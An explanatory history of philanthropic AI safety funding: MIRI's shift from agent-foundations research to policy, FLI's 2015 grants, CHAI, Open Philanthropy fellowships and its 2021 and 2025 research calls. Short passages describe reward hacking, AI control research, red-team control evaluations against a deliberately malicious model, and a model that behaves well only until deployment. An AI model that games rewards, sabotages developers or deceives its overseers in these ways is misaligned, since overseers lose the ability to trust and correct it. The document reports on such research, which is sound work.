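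In December 2020, Soares announced that the project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether it had failed because they had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others turned to different experiments.

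Soares gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly. He thought someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across most tasks, before alignment researchers had finished, so they had to replace projects that moved too slowly with ones that might be ready in time. His disappointment did not make him more hopeful about the approaches popular elsewhere, including those based on machine learning.

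### From research to policy

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. The agent-foundations team stayed the same size during 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy and public communication. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made them more pessimistic about how much time was left. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll that autumn on when AGI would arrive, and their median estimate was nine years. Policymakers and the public had meanwhile taken the idea of human extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI concluded that an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, though unlikely, was a better hope than solving alignment in time.

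In the 2016 review, Open Philanthropy's advisers had agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI by 2036. In the poll, the median estimate at MIRI for the arrival of AGI was around 2032, and MIRI was pessimistic partly because of recent progress in deep learning. Its leaders had come to share the advisers' doubt that the theory would be ready in time for the systems people were building. But they did not share the advisers' confidence in machine-learning research, and thought that most of the field was avoiding the hardest parts of the problem.

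Lisa Thiergart, who was at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities and added a dissenting note to the strategy update of January 2024. She thought research was what MIRI could do better than others in the medium and long term, and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers. She also thought the theorists' experience could help produce frameworks for safety standards. In her view, technical arguments aimed at regulators' scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

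Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not try to solve alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

### The end of the agent-foundations team

Under its new strategy, MIRI expected in January 2024 to continue its alignment research and expand the research team, though policy and communications would probably take priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that it was still supporting several technical programmes.

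Soon afterwards, *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced the end of the Visible Thoughts Project, which had offered more than $1 million in bounties for a new kind of dataset. MIRI had hoped that developers could use the dataset to train models to reveal more of their inner workings. In June, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI had closed both a machine-learning project and its theory team within about two months, which suggests that it had not simply come to prefer machine learning to theory.

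Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. MIRI said it closed the team because, as AI advanced quickly, the two became increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough, and turned to other priorities. MIRI still praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a genuine attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

Senior leaders considered keeping the team, either by giving it a different research focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit receives and administers money for a group that has no legal status of its own. Donors would have given money specifically for the team, and MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts. The leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense, but did not explain what was wrong with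 either option.

The second option would have required little of MIRI, so its rejection is harder to understand. MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development until people understood the problem much better, which would require research during the halt. If smarter people eventually took over the work, they would presumably benefit from existing theory. But the group might have been better off raising its own money and choosing its own direction than depending on an organisation that had little hope for its research.

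In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that dealing with the decision had also used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

MIRI still had money when it closed the team. It expected to end 2024 with about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, after spending a projected $5.6 million that year. Its leaders had been less optimistic at the time of the closure, having forecast earlier in 2024 that reserves would fall below two years' spending. The final figure was higher partly because costs were lower than planned and investments did well. MIRI was also expanding its communications and technical governance teams, which competed with the theory team for money. But even the earlier forecast would not have forced MIRI to dismiss the team within months.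 General support had let MIRI's leaders fund agent foundations when Open Philanthropy doubted its value, and it also let them decide to end that funding.

### Raising money without a theory team

At the end of 2024, MIRI did not know how many donors to its alignment research would also fund communications and policy. It thought the new work might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler and less technical.

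In 2025 MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI 2025). It expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserve and wanted to raise another $6 million to cover the next two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations. In its appeal, MIRI described two teams, one for communications and one for governance, and did not mention the theorists who had left the year before. It still supported "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its projected 2026 budget included $2.3 million for research, but this category now covered most of its governance work.

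Individual donors gave $1.8 million, and SFF's match brought the total to $3.4 million, about 57% of the target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), this was still its most successful fundraiser ever. Of roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they provided 62% of the individual donations, so a good part of MIRI's old support had survived the change of strategy.

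Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. MIRI listed Moskovitz as the donor, rather than Open Philanthropy, which by then had become Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz's gift was larger than any grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI while the theory team was there.

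## Grants to CHAI, university laboratories and fellows

Philanthropic money for AI safety reached universities in 2015, a year before Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI. The first sizeable sum came through a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston.

### The 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Its signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, this agreement among researchers moved Elon Musk to give $10 million. FLI offered $6 million of that money in a first round of grants. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy called the round the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic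 work on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, one of the advisers who would judge MIRI's papers a year later. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. The extra money also let FLI choose one-year and two-year projects and still use all of Musk's gift, which he had required it to spend evenly over three years.

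Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants, and a review panel chose 37. The institute put the total at about $7 million when it announced the winners, but its later archive, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. A centre for AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, received $1.5 million. About $450,000 went to conferences and education, and the remaining $5 million or so went to research projects in computer science, law, economics and other fields.

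At least two of the projects belonged to agent foundations. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein proposed toy models of agents that do not resist correction and a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Ramana Kumar, Fallenstein's co-author on the HOL paper, planned to build working versions of the partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle, which until then had existed only as proofs.

The panel also funded a direct rival to this approach at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. The researchers argued that proofs about self-improving systems rest on idealised assumptions, and that Löb's theorem would make such systems gradually lose trust in their successors. They proposed a system that changes itself in small, reversible steps and keeps only the changes that experience supports.

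Machine learning did well, but Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners and suspected that the rules were part of the reason. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it capped universities' overhead charges at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask those applicants why.

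The awards were small. AI Impacts received $49,310, which together with $8,700 from another institute paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Two years after the competition, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) put the average budget of many of the three-year projects at around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Grants of this size are much more useful to a professor who already has a salary and a laboratory than to someone who needs a full-time job.

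Still, the competition supported theory as well as machine learning. The Future of Life Institute lists MIRI's logical induction paper among the programme's results, along with "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on online learning with delays. Open Philanthropy had therefore helped pay for a competition that supported two of the papers its own reviewers criticised in 2016.

### CHAI and learning what people want

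One of the winners was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. In his project, he studied how a machine could learn what people want by observing them. That question became central to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he launched at Berkeley in 2016.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, so a designer does not have to write one. In 2016, Russell's group published "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" at Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper proposed a version in which a person and a machine play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows at the start. The person can act in ways that teach the machine, and the machine has a reason to watch and ask because it is not told what to maximise.

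People do not always act on their preferences, which makes those preferences harder to infer. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to someone preferring tea or coffee, and then observes them making tea. If it assumes that people always choose what they prefer, it becomes certain that they prefer tea, but if it assumes that they do so 80% of the time, it should put the probability at 80% and keep observing. People may also be unable to achieve what they want. Russell wrote in his summary of the project for the Future of Life Institute that the failure to cure cancer so far does not show that people don't care about it.

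This research has elements of both agent foundations and machine-learning safety. Russell's first objective was "a mathematical framework" for questions about value alignment, and he also wanted to know how the harm to people depends on a machine's capability and on how far its goals differ from theirs. MIRI's theorists might have pursued either aim. But the machines Russell studied learn from data, he planned experiments as well as proofs, and his students could publish at machine-learning conferences. The research therefore counts as ML-based safety research, though much of it was theory.

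Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, in the same month as its first grant to MIRI. It expected a centre at a major university to help researchers learn about AI safety and to establish the subject within machine learning and AI. Its study of how philanthropists had built other fields suggested that new academic centres were a common part of successful efforts. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of.

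These reasons concern Russell's standing and the value of an institution. Open Philanthropy described no review of his papers like the one it organised for MIRI. This was partly reasonable, because the centre had not yet produced anything and Russell's reputation already reflected the judgement of other computer scientists. But it meant that MIRI's theorists, unlike Russell, had to convince reviewers that particular theorems were valuable.

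CHAI's grant was 11 times as large as MIRI's but covered five years, so it came to about $1.1 million a year, against $500,000 for MIRI. Russell estimated that a fully funded centre would spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so he still had to raise money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that after two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its advisers.

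In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for CHAI's graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. In 2021 it renewed its support for another five years so that CHAI could expand its research and student training. Open Philanthropy updated the amount of this renewal to $11,955,246 in April 2024. The three grants total $17.7 million.

Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants to MIRI, all made by 2020, totaled $14.6 million. Over the same years it recommended only $5.8 million for CHAI, so MIRI's total was about two and a half times CHAI's until the 2021 renewal. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have abandoned MIRI for CHAI, even though little of MIRI's money may have gone to agent foundations.

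### Machine-learning laboratories

Several of the 2015 awards went to university groups that studied how trained systems fail. Percy Liang of Stanford proposed to work on systems that encounter conditions unlike those in their training and cannot detect the difference. A self-driving car, for example, might perform well on every validation test and then fail in a natural disaster. Liang wanted to lay theoretical groundwork for safer systems, as statistical learning theory had done for existing machine learning. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University planned algorithms that would detect unexpected changes in the world, rule out unsafe actions and then look for the best remaining one.

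Two other projects concerned adversarial robustness. Fuxin Li noted that pixel changes too slight for a person to see can cause an image-recognition network to make many more errors. Benjamin Rubinstein treated an attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker searches for a change to the input or training data that makes the system fail. Software can automate this search, and he planned to build tools that would let developers use it to test the security of a learning system.

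Open Philanthropy later made grants directly to machine-learning groups at Stanford, Berkeley, Montreal and MIT between 2017 and 2022. Several of these grants were for research on adversarial robustness. It also made small grants to support individual academics, including $55,000 to Johns Hopkins University for the work of Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard.

Professors could accept these grants while staying in the mainstream of their field. Robustness was already a recognised problem in machine learning, with its own conference papers and reviewers, so funders could rely on the field's usual signs of quality. Liang's proposal shows that a theorist could also win such a grant if the theory was about machine learning.

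### Doctoral fellowships

In 2018 Open Philanthropy began funding doctoral students through the Open Phil AI Fellowship. It made awards in five annual rounds, and each award lasted up to five years.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
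| 2022 | 11 | — | $1,840,000 |
| Total | 40 | | $8,710,000 |

The 40 fellowships together cost about $1 million more than MIRI's 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy accepted about one applicant in a hundred in 2021, and it chose its largest class the next year.

According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), Open Philanthropy looked for fellows with academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. It gave them "a broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable, and planned to bring them together once or twice a year to discuss one another's work.

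Many of the fellows studied subjects with a clear connection to safety. In the 2018 class, Aditi Raghunathan worked on systems that are provably reliable even when someone tries to fool them, and Ruth Fong worked on understanding the internal representations of neural networks. The next class, described in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019), included Smitha Milli, who studied how a system can learn what users want when their behaviour is not fully rational. The following year's class, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020), included Dan Hendrycks, who was building tests of how well models match human values, and Ethan Perez, who wanted learning methods that could eventually answer questions people cannot.

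Other projects were less obviously connected to safety. Noam Brown had built the first AI to defeat top players at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez was trying to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, and Cody Coleman was trying to make state-of-the-art models cheaper to produce. Counting all $8.7 million as safety research spending would therefore be a mistake.

None of the 25 fellows in the first three classes described research in agent foundations. Several were theorists, including Max Simchowitz, who studied learners that choose which data to collect, and Clare Lyle, who wanted theoretical tools to explain why modern methods generalise to new cases. The programme was for doctoral students in AI and machine learning, so independent researchers and students taking degrees in logic or decision theory were not eligible.

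### Retraining and ARENA

Open Philanthropy also paid for shorter training. Its $150,000 grant for MIRI's retraining programme in 2018 covered stipends and guidance for three to six months. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected the stipends to make it easier for people to leave their jobs and work on safety full-time. The timing fits MIRI's own needs, since it was then in the middle of an engineering-heavy project that theorists alone could not carry out.

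By 2025 the training was explicitly about machine learning. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) in January 2025, after earlier support in July 2024. The grant was nearly seven times the size of the MIRI programme's.

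### From a grant to a career

A doctoral fellowship gives a student time to work with a supervisor, who helps choose problems and introduces the student to other researchers. Universities and companies can judge the student's papers and degree without sharing Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk, and they can hire the researcher after the fellowship ends.

Some early recipients soon became supervisors. In 2015 FLI gave $88,050 to a summer programme under Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, and it also supported his workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning. By 2020 he was advising two of that year's new fellows, Hendrycks and Frances Ding, at Berkeley. Chris Maddison was a fellow in 2018, as a doctoral student at Oxford, and two years later he was supervising another fellow, Dami Choi, at Toronto. Liang, who had won a grant in the 2015 competition, supervised Raghunathan.

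The people in these examples also belonged to a small network. Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers at the time of the MIRI review, and Milli's supervisors included Anca Dragan, one of the researchers behind CHAI. A student who joined one of these groups met people who already understood what the funder was looking for.

The fellows had contacts in industry too. Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind when he received his fellowship, Gomez was working at Google Brain, and one of Perez's supervisors was at Facebook. Fellows could probably find well-paid work at such companies whether or not they wanted to continue in safety research. A theorist like Demski, who was looking for funding after MIRI closed his team, did not have those options. Open Philanthropy's announcements describe the fellows at the start of their awards, so they don't record how many stayed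 in safety research.

### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Academics with a salary or a place at a leading university are safe recipients, but a grant to them is less likely to change anything because they may do much the same research without it. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects in a grant competition would have found money elsewhere, though it said this was far from clear for most of them. It also argued that the competition had to succeed as a whole. Part of the purpose was to draw good applicants into AI safety, and they might have lost interest in the field if they had received nothing.

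By 2017 Open Philanthropy was more worried that researchers could win grants by describing their existing work in the language of AI safety, without trying to solve any open problem in controlling AI systems. FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the competition and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but a count of papers cannot reveal this problem because relabelled projects produce papers too.

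Dewey, who had helped to run the competition and had since joined Open Philanthropy, gave a rough assessment of the projects. He thought four were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He thought eight grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would probably have pursued similar projects anyway. He had not studied the projects in depth, had little confidence in these judgements and was not an independent assessor. His assessment still suggests that the competition led to a substantial amount of new research, though much less than the total it funded.

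The effect of Open Philanthropy's contribution is easier to estimate. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to add money, although FLI might still have funded some of them by shrinking other grants. After a year, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The case that funding made a difference is stronger for CHAI. Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. But he already had grants for his own research and his students, so some of the work on learning preferences would have gone ahead without a centre.

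The objection is hard to dismiss for the fellowships. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) offered a $40,000 annual stipend plus tuition and fees, and invited applications from students who already had funding. Those students did not need the award to do a doctorate, but it could still change what they worked on by freeing them from the terms of another grant and introducing them to people who cared about long-term risks. The best test would be to compare the fellows' later research with that of applicants who narrowly missed selection. Some years had nearly 400 applicants, which would be plenty for this comparison, but Open Philanthropy's announcements don't report one.

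## Calls for proposals that specified deep learning

Students who won Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships could largely choose their own research topics. In October 2021, however, Open Philanthropy published a call specifically for alignment projects "working with deep learning systems".

A call that specifies deep learning narrows the research a funder can choose from before anyone reviews an application. Researchers decide whether their work is eligible and whether the chance of winning is worth the time it takes to apply. Those who don't apply aren't counted as rejections, so a funder can turn down very few theorists and still fund almost none. The wording also influences what applicants propose, because a researcher with several possible projects will submit the one that fits the call best.

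### The 2021 call

Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million for projects lasting up to two years. Anyone could apply, including independent researchers, who had not been eligible for the doctoral fellowships. But Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote the call, were concerned with scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. One way to give such a network good objectives is to have people score its behaviour and train it to get high scores. They thought this could fail in several ways, and invited projects in four directions:

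- Measuring and forecasting risks such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.
- Improving human feedback on tasks that people find difficult, expensive or slow to judge.
- Interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a network, for instance by matching small parts of it to algorithms that people understand.
- Building AI systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe, while still performing well on standard tests.

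Applicants had until 10 January 2022 to propose a project in one of these directions. Open Philanthropy planned to shortlist applicants by late February, ask them further questions or interview them, and decide by late March. Winners had to send a three-page progress report every six months. Open Philanthropy would also pay for access to commercial language models.

Before publishing the call, Open Philanthropy asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum to comment on a draft, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which had a lower limit of $750,000. In the invitation, *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy’s AI alignment RFP*, it warned that the research directions were unlikely to change, so theorists on the forum could suggest improvements but had little chance of getting their own subject added.

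Beckstead and Jacob Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 review of MIRI. Steinhardt is listed as a co-author of the research direction on measuring risks in *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021).

A proposal to extend logical induction would not have fitted any of the four directions. The closest was honesty, where Beckstead and Bergal welcomed new definitions and concepts. A theorist might have offered a better account of what it means for a system to believe something. But the definitions had to be useful for machine-learning research, and the project had to concern deep learning.

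Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists grants totaling $14,459,002, awarded in April 2022. It names 24 recipients and gives an institution, nearly always a university, for 20 of them. If the list is complete, the average award was about $600,000, or $300,000 a year for a two-year project. That annual figure is about five times the yearly budget of many projects in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition.

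Seven of the recipients worked on human feedback, seven on truthful and honest AI, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks. One of the interpretability researchers was Ruth Fong, a 2018 fellow who had moved to Princeton. The other two recipients, Chelsea Finn of Stanford and James Payor, were outside these four directions, and Open Philanthropy did not describe their projects.

The recorded total rose to Open Philanthropy's figure of $15,700,072 in March 2024 and then to $16,604,737 in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). The later list also has 24 names, but four more academics replace the four people whom the earlier one listed without an institution. Neither list is described as complete, so the change does not show that the four lost their grants.

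### General support for empirical groups

Open Philanthropy also funded ML-based safety research in other ways, including a joint programme with the National Science Foundation and general support for organisations. In August 2022 it gave Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, $10.7 million in general support, equal to nearly three-quarters of the total awarded through the 2021 call. In November it gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million, also in general support.

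Redwood's general support let it choose its own research questions, and Open Philanthropy later asked other people to study some of them. The laboratory helped pioneer AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to sabotage its developers. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed tests of AI control safeguards among the topics on which it most wanted proposals, and cited work by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as an example. MIRI had a similar opportunity, but it spent much of its money on a mostly private project that it later judged to have largely failed.

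General support grants also funded some theoretical work. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which did theoretical work on machine-learning systems and tested models, received $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million that November.

### What the 2024 grants paid for

People sometimes repeat the claim that 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding in a recent year went to evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. The figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a post on the LessWrong forum whose author spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grant database.

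The sample was $28 million of technical grants made in 2024, so 68% is about $19 million. The author excluded policy grants and sorted the rest by subject, usually from the name of the grant alone, and warned in the *Brief analysis* that there were definitely errors. This method works reasonably well for a grant named after a benchmark but badly for general support, where the name does not indicate what the organisation studied. The method therefore cannot measure how much went to agent foundations.

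The main finding is still probably right. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports spending roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for language-model agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. The two figures may not cover the same grants, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

The post also reports that technical funding for everything except evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022, which implies a drop from about $45 million to $9 million. The deep-learning awards and Redwood's grant came to $25 million in 2022, so the absence of a few large awards could account for much of the fall. The fall also affected machine-learning work such as interpretability, so ML researchers whose projects did not produce evaluations could also have had difficulty getting funding in 2024.

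Open Philanthropy was short of staff to assess technical proposals. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote that its grantmaking had been limited for a year or two by this shortage, which was partly due to trouble hiring. He also wrote that when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. Such a search can find only projects that the searchers recognise as excellent, and excellence is harder to recognise in an unfamiliar subject.

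In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and would not expand into new causes by default. Open Philanthropy said it would need a higher bar for grants that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. It gave research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration as an example of a possible new area it could not pursue. Good Ventures became willing to fund this research again in 2025.

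The announcement did not mention agent foundations, and Good Ventures still planned to increase its giving in its existing areas. The announcement may have made it harder for theorists to find funding in 2024, but it cannot explain the earlier move towards machine learning, because it came about four years after Open Philanthropy's last known general-support grant to MIRI and two years after the deep-learning awards.

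### The 2025 call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals again with *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which had a larger budget and a much longer list of topics. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, and could pay for anything from access to a language model to a new research organisation.

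Researchers first sent a 300-word expression of interest by 15 April, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. It then asked promising applicants for a research plan, timeline and budget. It could usually decide on a small grant after a short video call, but larger grants required more discussion. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had barely thought about the topics.

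The call listed 21 research areas in five groups. The funder was especially eager to fund some of them and warned that it would have a high bar for others.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
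| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

Open Philanthropy (2025) set out what it wanted in each area in a separate guide, often in great detail. For control evaluations, applicants needed realistic, valuable tasks that would also give a malicious model a chance to do harm. One team would design safeguards, and another would control the model and try to achieve a harmful goal before the first team shut it down.

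The criteria for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, were just as specific. An attacker gets full access to the model's weights and some of the facts the researchers tried to remove. The method fails if the attacker can use these to recover others. With a test like this, a reviewer can judge a result without first having to decide what counts as progress.

The $40 million was a spending plan. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a list of the awards, so there is no way to tell how much went to each area.

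### Where theory could qualify

The 2025 call had more room for theory than the 2021 call. One of Open Philanthropy's favourite topics was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, testing it on a million random inputs gives only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of seeing the problem. Researchers hoped to estimate the probability from the model's internal activations instead. Open Philanthropy recommended this topic to people with strong theoretical backgrounds, but preferred cases in which ordinary sampling could check the answer.

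Another area was the theory of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to produce one solution when several would fit the data. For example, a network that behaves well because it has adopted its designers' goals might do as well in training as one that behaves well only until deployment. A theory of inductive biases might predict which one training is more likely to produce. Applicants had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. Logical induction, with its impractical algorithm, would have had trouble meeting these conditions.

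Open Philanthropy did include agent foundations, under "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI". It said it might fund research on how to identify agents, which superintelligent minds would be stable when they reflected on themselves, and whether an AI represents its goals separately from its beliefs. A proposal on the Löbian obstacle could have fitted the question about stability. The existing work it cited included an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theorists MIRI had hired in 2017.

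Applicants in this area needed a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult problems. Experiments were welcome but not required, so purely theoretical work could in principle have won a grant. But this was one of the areas with a high bar, and Open Philanthropy advised anyone considering more than one area to choose another, which was easy for machine-learning researchers but not possible for theorists who worked only on agency. The need for a strong record also favoured people like Abram Demski over students who wanted to enter the field, although Open Philanthropy welcomed newcomers to machine-learning safety.

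Applicants could also respond to the call for "new moonshots", in which Open Philanthropy sought entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems and offered grants of three or six months to develop a proposal. It still required some opportunity for real-world feedback, and again set a high bar. It was also willing to fund some research outside the 21 areas, but gave priority to applications that fitted them.

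### Why Open Philanthropy preferred experiments

Open Philanthropy thought researchers should answer questions about current language models by experiment wherever possible, rather than by "doing math or theorizing". Experiments can show researchers that they are wrong, whereas progress on understanding agency had been "extremely difficult and divorced from real-world AI systems". Open Philanthropy thought the subject had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals about agency from misguided ones. It also wanted results that could eventually apply to systems like the ones developers were building.

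Open Philanthropy nevertheless accepted much of the theorists' case. It expected many safety techniques to fail once AI systems could outsmart the people overseeing them, and thought techniques that lasted would probably require fundamental research and a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. Such research often takes years or decades to become useful, but Open Philanthropy thought there might be enough time if AI progress slowed or if AI assistants could speed up the research. Soares had also argued that people needed a principled understanding of advanced AI before they could align it. Open Philanthropy and the theorists mainly disagreed about whether to study ideal agents or trained networks.

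Theorists can reply that how easily a funder can evaluate research is a poor guide to its importance. MIRI had raised a similar objection to the 2016 review. Open Philanthropy partly conceded this point in 2025, when it said that its list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew and that it did not claim the list contained the most important ones.

Still, a funder has good reason to care about ease of evaluation. Suppose one in ten theory proposals and one in ten experimental proposals are useful, and that a useful theory project is worth three units and a useful experiment one. A funder that cannot tell which theory proposals are useful will get about one useful project from ten theory grants, worth three units. If its reviewers can pick experiments well enough that half prove useful, ten grants for experiments are worth five units, so the funder does better with experiments.

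This argument depends on the funder's ignorance, which Open Philanthropy could address by hiring logicians or giving a budget to someone whose judgement of theory it trusted. It had found a qualified reviewer for the HOL paper in 2016, though such people were scarce. But better reviewers would not settle the dispute about relevance. By 2025 the success of language models had made deep learning look like a much more likely route to transformative AI than it had in 2016. That strengthened the case for studying neural networks, but Open Philanthropy itself doubted that methods tested on current models would work on far more capable ones.

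### Project Tailwind

After becoming Coefficient Giving, the funder began looking for people to start new organisations. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* said that most activities that could help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders did not receive promising applications. In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. *Project Tailwind* compares what AI needs with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors.

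Founders can ask for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, or $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, funding to develop an idea is usually a research or planning grant lasting 9 to 18 months, and the recipient does not need to have set up a legal entity. Promising candidates send a proposal describing their record and plans, then have a short pitch meeting. The strongest may go straight to the meeting.

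Project Tailwind accepts theoretical work. Applicants must explain convincingly how their work would reduce catastrophic risk, but they do not have to run experiments. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas that its grantmakers want to fund and invites people to propose others. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they will have to work with "limited feedback loops", a problem familiar to theorists.

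For many theorists, the obstacle is having to found something. Coefficient Giving wants people who move quickly and can build excellent teams, and is particularly interested in experience with machine learning, complex engineering, auditing or running organisations. A mathematician might qualify through "strong technical ability". But a researcher who wants a salary and a few years to think is a poor match, and even the smallest grants may be larger than they need.

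Other grants that year suggest that Coefficient Giving had become more willing to fund mathematics. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which also announced Project Tailwind, reported $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that would expand "rigorous alignment research". The grant was Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. The funder also approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

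Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after its first conversation about it, whereas the long review of MIRI in 2016 had led to a grant one-twentieth the size. Coefficient Giving had sped up its decisions because it thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years, which explains part of the difference. A Fields Medal is also evidence of mathematical ability that a funder can use without judging any particular theorem, and MIRI's theorists had no comparable credential. Coefficient Giving did not say whether the institute's mathematicians would study ideal agents or neural networks.

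## The National Science Foundation's safety programme

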